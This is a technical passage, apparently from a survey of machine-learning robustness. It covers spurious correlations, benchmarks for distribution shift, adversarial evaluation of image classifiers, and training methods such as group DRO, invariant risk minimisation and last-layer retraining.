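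Their explanation is that a model memorises wrong labels with the help of many irrelevant features, each with a small weight. In distribution these weights do little harm. Under a shift that moves the irrelevant features against the model's weights, the small effects add up. For a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift flips a correct positive answer with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

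$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest weights on those features, $\gamma$ is the average shift against the weights, $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies, and $C$ is the classifier's largest positive score. If every weight is 0.1, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are 1, and $C$ is 5, the error rate is at least 57% with 60 irrelevant features and above 99.99% with 100. More training data adds wrong labels for the classifier to memorise, and it uses more irrelevant features to do so. In the paper's simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

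Most benchmarks show a rising line all the same, and some researchers took this as evidence that spurious features rarely matter in practice. The cows and camels suggest another reading. Imagine classifiers that follow the background rule on a share $p$ of the photographs and the shape rule on the rest. Their accuracy on the training mix is $0.92+0.03p$. If a share $q$ of the animals in the new test set stand on their usual background, accuracy there is $0.92+(q-0.92)p$. Plotted against each other, the two give a line with slope

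$$\frac{q-0.92}{0.03}.$$

With random backgrounds ($q=0.5$), out-of-distribution accuracy falls 14 points for each point gained in distribution. With $q=0.97$, it rises 1.7 points instead, and the classifiers that rely most on the background do best on both tests. A positive slope can therefore mean that the shortcut still works in the new test set.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), which describes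 the work for a general audience, gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, but testing it on a second hospital's archive may not reveal the problem, because those X-rays contain tubes too.

A benchmark on which ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift can fairly be called "misspecified" if its purpose is to test for shortcuts. But it is adequate for a developer who only wants to know how well a satellite classifier will perform in three years, and the best advice for that developer is to improve ordinary accuracy.

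Average accuracy on a test set can hide a large subset of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark, recorded which test images each model got right, and used an optimiser to search for such subsets. Across models, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, but a correlation of −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of them.

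Both can be true if accuracy changes more on the smaller part. For example, if a one-point gain in in-distribution accuracy came with a 0.2-point loss on the 55,000 images and a 3-point gain on the others, overall accuracy would rise by about half a point, even though accuracy would fall slightly for most patients.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. The researchers tested each subset on models that were not used to choose it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method does not simply pick difficult or mislabelled images. People can also make some sense of the subsets. Among the camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues' study, the selected subset excluded centred bobcats in daylight, which resemble the training images, and included partly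 hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The size of the problem varies greatly. In a benchmark that trains on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tests on sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

### When the test may be in the training data

All these measurements assume that researchers know which distribution a model trained on. The cartoons and sketches in ImageNet-R are out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet alone. But models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, have seen many cartoons and sketches. They may even have seen the test images, many of which came from Flickr and other public sites.

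Exact copies are the easier problem, because researchers can search for them. They could change a score by as much as the differences researchers want to measure. If 3% of a shifted test set appeared in training, and the model got all of those images right but only 70% of the others, the copies would add 0.9 points to its score. Most of the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 was between one and two points. For CLIP, the effect seems to have been small. OpenAI checked 35 test sets, found a median overlap of 2.2%, and estimated that the copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

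Even after copies are removed, it is unclear what counts as out of distribution, because a model can train on thousands of other cartoon dogs. Miller and colleagues noted that pretraining changes the meaning of "in-distribution", and its effect varied across their datasets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, but on the camera-trap images of WILDS they followed a different one. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on them also left the line, and lost less accuracy between the old and the new test images. They still lost some, so part of the usual drop comes from harder images and part from training on the original distribution.

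The effective robustness of a web-trained model therefore depends on what one puts on the horizontal axis. ImageNet accuracy is the natural yardstick for a model trained on ImageNet, but for CLIP it is one more unfamiliar test. In 2023 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed controlling for accuracy on several test sets at once, chosen to cover the training distributions of all the models in the comparison. Much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models then went away. (What causes the rest is a question about training data, which a later section takes up.)

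One alternative is to look for a cue that misleads a model, whatever its training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a test built around spurious correlations for models that answer questions about images. The best model tested got 37.9% right. Such a test shows that a shortcut exists, but measuring how much the shortcut lowers accuracy requires an in-distribution counterpart.

### Shifts built to order

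The dispute over the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 was possible because nobody could say exactly what had changed between the two datasets. Recent benchmarks for robots and driving are instead designed around a specific, named change.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) creates a distribution shift from existing data. It tests trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where the cars and pedestrians around a self-driving vehicle will go. The researchers score about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes on a chosen property, such as the risk to the vehicle, and set aside one end of the range, for instance the riskiest 15%. Models train on the remaining scenes and are tested on those set aside. A uniform random split of the same recordings shows how each model performs without the shift.

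Each model gets two scores. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive predictor that uses no information about the road or the other traffic. Stability compares them with the model's own errors under the random split, and a score of 1 means no loss. For each of five error measures, the score is the geometric mean of two ratios, one from familiar scenes and one from unfamiliar ones. The final score is the average of the five results.

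The second score, stability, can be misleading. In one test, the unfamiliar scenes are those with the most irrelevant traffic, which the researchers delete to see whether the forecasts change. The Wayformer model's error in predicting final positions was 21% higher than in familiar scenes, but its rate of predicted collisions was 37% lower, probably because the scenes were emptier. Including the collision measure raises its stability from 0.86 to 0.92. The naive predictor scores 0.95 because its forecasts were already inaccurate in familiar scenes.

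*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot arms in simulation. Several control systems (policies) succeed in more than 95% of attempts on LIBERO, the benchmark it extends, but some of that success does not reflect an understanding of the task. When the researchers removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, policies still made the movements to grasp it, and when they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the movements stayed nearly the same. LIBERO-Pro2.0 adds 22 changes that are in place before the robot starts and 20 that occur while it is working. Human reviewers checked that every altered task was still possible.

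Changes during the task cut the success rate of 17 policies by an average of 26.5 percentage points. For one policy, whether a change did more harm before or during the task depended on what changed. It succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location moved before the task started and 29.2% when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it happened during the task.

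The paper stresses that success under normal conditions does not determine how policies rank under shift. For example, FastWAM scored 97.8% normally and 70.1% when things changed during the task, while π0.5 scored 93.3% and 73.8%. In the paper's published scores, the correlation between normal success and success under shift is 0.94 across all 17 policies and 0.77 among the 14 that succeed more than 85% of the time under normal conditions. Normal success is therefore useful for telling weak policies from strong ones, but less reliable for choosing among the strong ones.

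### Why a failed attack proves little

Ordinary accuracy barely predicts accuracy on adversarial inputs. The attacks described earlier took Ilyas and colleagues' standard classifier from high accuracy to zero. Miller and colleagues' derivation of the line shows why we should not expect a link, because the derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model, while an attacker studies the model to choose that direction.

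Measuring robust accuracy is also harder than measuring accuracy under a natural shift. A natural test set is a fixed list of images. Robust accuracy refers to the worst permitted change to each image, which nobody can find by checking every possibility. Researchers run an attack and count the images that survive, and so

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any particular attack}.$$

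A high figure on the right may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

Defensive distillation, a method from 2015, shows that an attack can fail against a model that is no more robust than before. The method trained a network with its outputs divided by a large number, such as 100, and then left out the division when the network was in use. This cut the success rate of existing attacks on handwritten digits from 95% to 0.5%, but in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time.

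A gradient-based attack follows the slope of the log loss, which is $1/(1+e^{m})$ at margin $m$. At a margin of 4 the slope is 0.018, and the attack works normally. Multiplying all the model's outputs by 100 raises the margin to 400 and shrinks the slope to about $10^{-174}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged. But the multiplication doesn't change any of the model's answers, so the decision boundary and the nearest adversarial example stay where they were. An attacker who knows about the scaling can divide the outputs by 100 and attack as before.

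Some defences appear robust only because they deprive attackers of useful gradients, which researchers call gradient masking. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. The attackers ran the real step when computing the network's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws to get a usable direction.

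Several checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attack that uses the model's own gradients should beat one developed on another model. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the whole image. When a defence fails one of these checks, the attack is probably flawed.

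### AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation

Many of the misleading results came from weak attacks with badly chosen settings. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them follow gradients and automatically halve their step size when progress stalls. Another searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients and instead tries random square patches of colour, checking the model's output as it goes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

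One of the gradient attacks uses a loss designed to withstand the scaling trick. Let $z_y$ be the output for the correct class, and let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ be the three largest outputs. In its basic form, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

One of the losses AutoAttack uses is a ratio of differences between the model's outputs, so multiplying every output by 100 doesn't change the attacker's gradient. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

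AutoAttack became a shared standard that made results comparable, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, adopted it. RobustBench generally accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of a defence that doesn't meet these conditions, because none of its four attacks takes account of how that defence works.

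In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, to get around thirteen out of thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the developers had tried to evaluate their defences adaptively. No single technique worked against all of them. For each defence, the team worked out which component its robustness depended on and chose a loss that an attacker could reduce only by defeating that component. Several of the original evaluations had instead optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

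Adaptive evaluation thus depends on the skill and patience of the evaluators, and developers have little incentive to break their own defence. The robustness it measures is only an upper bound, which a better attack may lower years later. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but only for a narrow set of changes and with some loss of model accuracy. A stronger search does not widen the threat model to cover, for example, a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign. This problem is greater for language models, because an attacker may write any text and there is no agreed equivalent of a small change.

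## Can a different training objective make a model ignore spurious features?

Developers can use worst-group accuracy to detect a shortcut only after training. If they can name the groups beforehand, they can also build them into the training objective, so that a model that relies on the background no longer gets a low loss. These methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know: the group of every training example, the groups of a small extra sample, or only which farm or hospital each example came from. Methods that need less information require stronger assumptions about the data.

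### Equal weight for every group

Reweighting divides the loss on each training example by its group's share of the data, $\hat p_g$:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

In the cow and camel data, each cow on sand and each camel on grass now counts 19 times as much as an animal on its usual background. By weight, half of the animals on grass are cows and half are camels, so the background no longer predicts the label. A model that uses only the background can do no better than assign 50% to each label, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, the same as before any training. Keeping its old confidence of 95% would raise its loss to 1.52. The shape rule is equally accurate in all four groups, so its loss stays at 0.279.

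Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. The developer keeps 50 photographs from each group, for a total of 200 out of the original 2,000, and trains on them as usual.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights are a poor choice when some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for it that works with large networks. It maintains a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

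$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g\,R_g(\theta),$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. Before each change to the parameters, the algorithm updates the weights:

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta R_h}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast weight moves to the groups with high loss. Take the two-weight model from the cow and camel calculation at the point where it is 95% confident in the background and has hardly learned the shape. With $\eta=1$, one update of all four groups gives:

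| Group | Photographs | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 0.05 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 0.05 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 3.00 | 25% | 47.5% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 3.00 | 25% | 47.5% |

Under ordinary training, the forces on the background weight cancel at this point, because 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0. With the new group weights, the force is 0.05 × 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.95 = −0.90, so the next step reduces the model's reliance on the background. With clear outlines, the force on the shape weight rises from 0.095 to 0.905. The step size of 1 only simplifies the arithmetic. With $\eta=0.01$, each minority weight moves from 25% to 25.4%, and these changes add up over many batches until the group losses even out.

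An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer per pass through the data. They prove that, for convex losses, its error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

If the loss is convex, a developer can always match group DRO by choosing suitable fixed group weights. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for that case Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with one parameter and two training examples. The best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1. Group DRO also did better in practice on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign that the sentences contradict each other. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal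 group weights and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal weights seem to have overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the rest.

### How large networks defeat the weights

Changing the training objective can fail to help if the network can memorise its training data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. With standard settings, ordinary training produced a network that classified every training image correctly but had 60.0% accuracy on the worst group in testing. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% on the worst group. Once a network fits every training example, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so the average loss and the worst-group loss are both already near their minimum.

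A short calculation shows how little the weights then matter. At a large margin $m$, the log loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, and

$$19\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln 19)}\approx e^{-(m-2.94)}.$$

Counting an exception 19 times therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.94 from its margin. This correction is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they have grown to 300. Sagawa and colleagues, in their later paper on model size, use the fact that gradient descent on their linear model approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without the example weights.

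One remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. The 2019 paper raised the penalty on large weights from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0, and group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. With the same penalty, ordinary training fell to 21.3%, because a network that cannot fit every example minimises its average loss by fitting the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. A further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This gives priority to small groups, which tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

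Subsampling instead changes which solution requires less memorising. To fit all 2,000 cows and camels, a network that relies on the background must memorise the 100 exceptions, while one that relies on shape must memorise the 160 animals with misleading outlines. In the subsample of 200, those numbers are 100 and 16, so relying on shape requires less memorising, whereas reweighting leaves the original numbers unchanged. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data misclassified 15.1% of its worst group, against 25.6% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%, so discarding most of the data did little harm to average accuracy.

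### Learning from early mistakes

Labelling the group of every example is expensive. For online comments, it means recording each identity that a comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a network's mistakes in place of those labels. The method trains a first network for a limited time and collects the training examples that this network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each misclassified example repeated a fixed number of times.

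If the first network has learned only the background rule, its mistakes are the 100 exceptions, and repeating each of them 19 times balances the groups. In practice, the mistakes include other examples too. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but that group made up only 19.1% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced every misclassified example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86.0% instead of 86.7%), so the benefit comes from the mix of groups and not from the particular pictures.

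If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes no useful mistakes. It also helps to make the list of mistakes only once. A related method minimises the loss on the worst fraction of examples and reselects that fraction throughout training. Its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%, and the share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples varied between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues updated their own list every ten passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

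The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first run, the number of repeats and the usual training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A few labels were enough on Waterbirds, where 119 validation images gave 86.9%. But someone must already have identified the shortcut to provide even those labels. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* makes the same objection to methods without group annotations in general, because their validation sets rely on assumptions that real applications do not meet.

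### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use such a labelled sample more directly. Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then replaces only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into an answer. It fits the new layer on a small sample with equal numbers from every group, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

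| Method on Waterbirds | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tuning | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Reweighting | Training and tuning | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Subsampling | Training and tuning | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% |

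These figures come from three papers with different tuning, and the results for ordinary training alone range from 63.7% to 74.9%. Deep feature reweighting's lead over group DRO is too small to mean much, and on CelebA group DRO is ahead, with 88.9% against 88.3%. Both methods do far better than ordinary training. The fall in average accuracy is expected, since the background helps on data with the original mix.

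The success of training a new last layer is consistent with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the earlier layers keep most of the information about the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this directly by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal images scored 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey images. Another network, trained on data in which the background always matched the class, scored 38.4% on the worst group of the normal images and 94% on the grey ones.

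These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned the bird features there. The same paper therefore trained networks from scratch on images that joined a handwritten digit to a second picture, much like those Shah and colleagues used to study simplicity bias. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could predict the second picture's class almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always predicted the label, this still worked well if the second picture was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Networks thus seem to neglect the core feature completely only when the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn. In less extreme cases, they learn the core feature but underuse it.

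Retraining only the last layer also has limits. When texture and shape conflict, standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, and follow the shape in only 21.4% of such images. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies a similar idea to networks that predict one column of a table from the others. These networks take labelled rows as context and weight them when predicting a new row. The method keeps the learned representations fixed and uses group DRO to adjust only how the network weights the context, which takes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of one model. It needs no group labels, because it clusters the representations within each class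 and treats the clusters as groups. In a simulation, the median weight on context rows from the same group rose from 0.23 to 0.56 for minority-group rows. The method improved average worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks, but it depends on the clusters matching the groups that matter.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes a developer knows where each example came from but not which groups to define. Suppose the cows and camels come in equal numbers from two farms. At the first, 97% of the animals stand on their usual background, and at the second 93%, so the pooled figure is still 95%. The outline predicts the animal correctly 92% of the time at both. The background is the better predictor on each farm, but its reliability changes between farms, which suggests it may change again elsewhere.

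Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this clue into an objective. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$, which turns them into an answer. With $R^e$ for the loss in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every }e.$$

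The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment. A representation that contains only the background doesn't meet this requirement, because the best prediction for an animal on grass is a 97% chance of a cow at the first farm and 93% at the second. A representation that contains only the outline does meet it, because the best prediction is 92% at both farms.

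This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output $f$ by a number $v$ and measures whether moving $v$ away from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment:

$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dv}R^e(vf)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2\right].$$

For the background rule at 95% confidence, the derivative is −0.059 at the first farm, where the rule is slightly underconfident, and +0.059 at the second, where it is slightly overconfident. The squares add up to only 0.007, while the rule's combined loss is 0.16 lower than the shape rule's, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 23 before the shape rule achieves a lower value of the objective. In the original demonstration on Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments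 and in 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 17% with ordinary training and 67% with IRM, and the ceiling for a model using shape was again 75%.

IRM provably fails when there are too few environments. Suppose each photograph also carries two measurements, greenness and brightness, and each equals the label (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. The strengths are 3 and 1 at the first farm, and 1 and 3 at the second. Neither measurement is stable by itself, but their sum equals four times the label plus the same noise at both farms. The sum therefore satisfies the constraint, and it predicts the label 99.8% of the time. At a new farm with strengths of −3 and −1, it would be wrong 99.8% of the time. A third training farm with a different total strength would usually reveal that the sum is unstable. In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski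 proved more generally that, for a linear model, IRM can fail in this way unless the environments outnumber the dimensions of the spurious features. For non-linear models, they constructed predictors that incur almost no penalty in training but behave like an ordinarily trained model on test data that differ enough from the training data.

The penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces. Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can select a predictor that does worse in new environments than one trained the ordinary way, even with unlimited data and in problems very similar to the original demonstration. Memorisation can also make the penalty vanish, because a network that fits every training example with large margins has nearly zero loss and nearly zero derivatives in all environments, whatever features it used.

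### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for training on several environments and reported gains under different conditions. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare these methods fairly. It contains seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one of the domains and is tested on the one left out, and every method gets the same network and the same search over settings. None of the specialised methods beat the average accuracy of carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point.

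The results depended heavily on how the developer chose the settings. On Colored MNIST, IRM and ordinary training both scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored about 68% and ordinary training 58%. IRM therefore did better only with data that a developer facing an unknown domain does not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

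DomainBed gives a good reason to tune ordinary training properly before trying anything else. It is weaker evidence against IRM's idea, because Salaudeen and colleagues found that in many benchmarks of this type the shortcut still works in the test domain.

### What a single dataset cannot reveal

Without an explanation, the labels 0 and 1 on the 2,000 photographs could name either animals or landscapes. If they name animals, the background is spurious and 100 animals stand in unusual places. If they name landscapes, the animal is spurious and 100 pictures are mislabelled. The files are identical in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same model for both and will be wrong in one of them. More photographs from the same source would not help.

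Information about which feature is spurious has to come from outside that distribution. Each method brings it in at a different point.

| Method | Information beyond inputs and labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, subsampling, group DRO | Group of every training example | The named groups cover the shifts that will occur |
| Deep feature reweighting | Groups in a small balanced sample | The same, and the network has already learned the core feature |
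| Just Train Twice | Groups in the validation data | Early mistakes are mostly minority examples and not wrong labels |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment of every training example | The shortcut's reliability varies between environments, the core feature's does not, and there are enough environments |

In the landscape reading, Just Train Twice would repeat each of the 100 mislabelled pictures 19 times. This would make the model worse, even though the procedure is the same as in the animal reading.

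### Generative classifiers

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report gains with no group labels at all, even for tuning. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, how probable an image is given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

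For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. They repeat this with many samples of noise, which makes classification impractically slow. For text, they put a label at the start of each passage and choose the label that makes the words most probable.

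When all models were trained from scratch, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training and 32.9% for Just Train Twice, which was tuned here without group labels. These numbers are not comparable with those in the earlier table, whose networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The generative classifier did best under shift on all five benchmarks, though on CelebA it beat a class-balanced ordinary classifier by only half a point. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

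Generative training does not solve the identification problem. If a generative model learned the distribution of the cow and camel photographs perfectly, Bayes' rule would give the same $p(y\mid x)$ as a perfect ordinary classifier. Trained on that mix, both models would follow the background when it conflicts with the outline. The generative approach can help only where ordinary training fails to learn a core feature that would have predicted the label better.

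The generative classifier's gains seem to come from modelling the whole input. An ordinary classifier learns little more from an example once it classifies it confidently, but a generative one can always improve its model of the input, including features such as the animal in a photo. On CivilComments, gradients from majority examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but grew slightly for the generative one. Adding the task of modelling the text to an ordinary classifier did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the added task and 35.7% without it, compared with 61.4% for the generative version of the same network.

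The advantage of generative classifiers rests on an implicit assumption that the core feature is also the most consistent one. In a simulation with Gaussian features, Li and colleagues found that when the core feature varied little within each class, a generative linear classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they quadrupled the core feature's standard deviation, the generative classifier did worse both in and out of distribution.

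### When exceptions are very rare

Benchmarks such as CelebA have more than a thousand minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested several corrections with far fewer. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images across training and validation, with eight training and two validation examples in each minority group. A medical dataset of ovarian follicles had 93 training examples in its smallest group. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the true groups were known.

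| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, background brightness as shortcut | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| CelebA hair colour, gender as shortcut | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Follicles, size as shortcut | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Deep feature reweighting helped little with eight examples per group but worked well with 93. The weak result with eight is partly due to the set-up. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so there was almost no loss to reduce. They also applied group DRO to a biased network that was already trained, instead of training with it from the start.

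Two validation examples from a minority group are too few for choosing settings. A model that guesses on that group gets both right a quarter of the time, so a search over twenty settings will produce about five perfect scores by luck. Delzer and Bender found that, for the other corrections they tested, validation accuracy often overstated test accuracy and sometimes favored the wrong settings.

They also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. This worked for the squares, but never for CelebA hair colour, where the clusters followed background colour instead of gender. In a set of tissue slides, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the difference between hospitals. Even when the method worked, a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand.

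Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop, was the most consistent method. It edits each image until the biased network's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In these experiments the expert was a second network trained on balanced data, which supplied information about the core feature that the biased data lacked. The correction comes mainly from new examples rather than a new objective.

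## Which training data teach patterns that keep working?

A model stops relying on a cue when its training data contain enough cases in which the cue fails. The cow and camel photographs give an idea of how many are enough. When the background and the shape disagree, the best classifier follows the cue with the larger log odds of being right. For the shape rule, which is 92% accurate, these are ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44. For the background they are

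$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of animals on an unusual background. At the original 5% this is 2.94, so the background wins. It drops below 2.44 once $\lambda$ passes 8%, and 66 more photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would do that, since 166 exceptions out of 2,066 is just over 8%. Another 2,000 photographs from the same source would change nothing, because they would bring only 100 exceptions and leave the share at 5%.

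Real networks may need more exceptions than this, since they tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract. Still, adding new exceptions has an advantage over giving the old ones more weight. Past the 8% mark, a network that relies on the background has more photographs to memorise than one that relies on the shape, so memorising the exceptions is no longer the easier solution.

Developers can collect such cases, make them from the examples they have, or delete examples in which the cue works. The least targeted approach is to collect data from so many places that most shortcuts fail somewhere. The best-studied model trained this way is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web.

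### The robustness gains of CLIP

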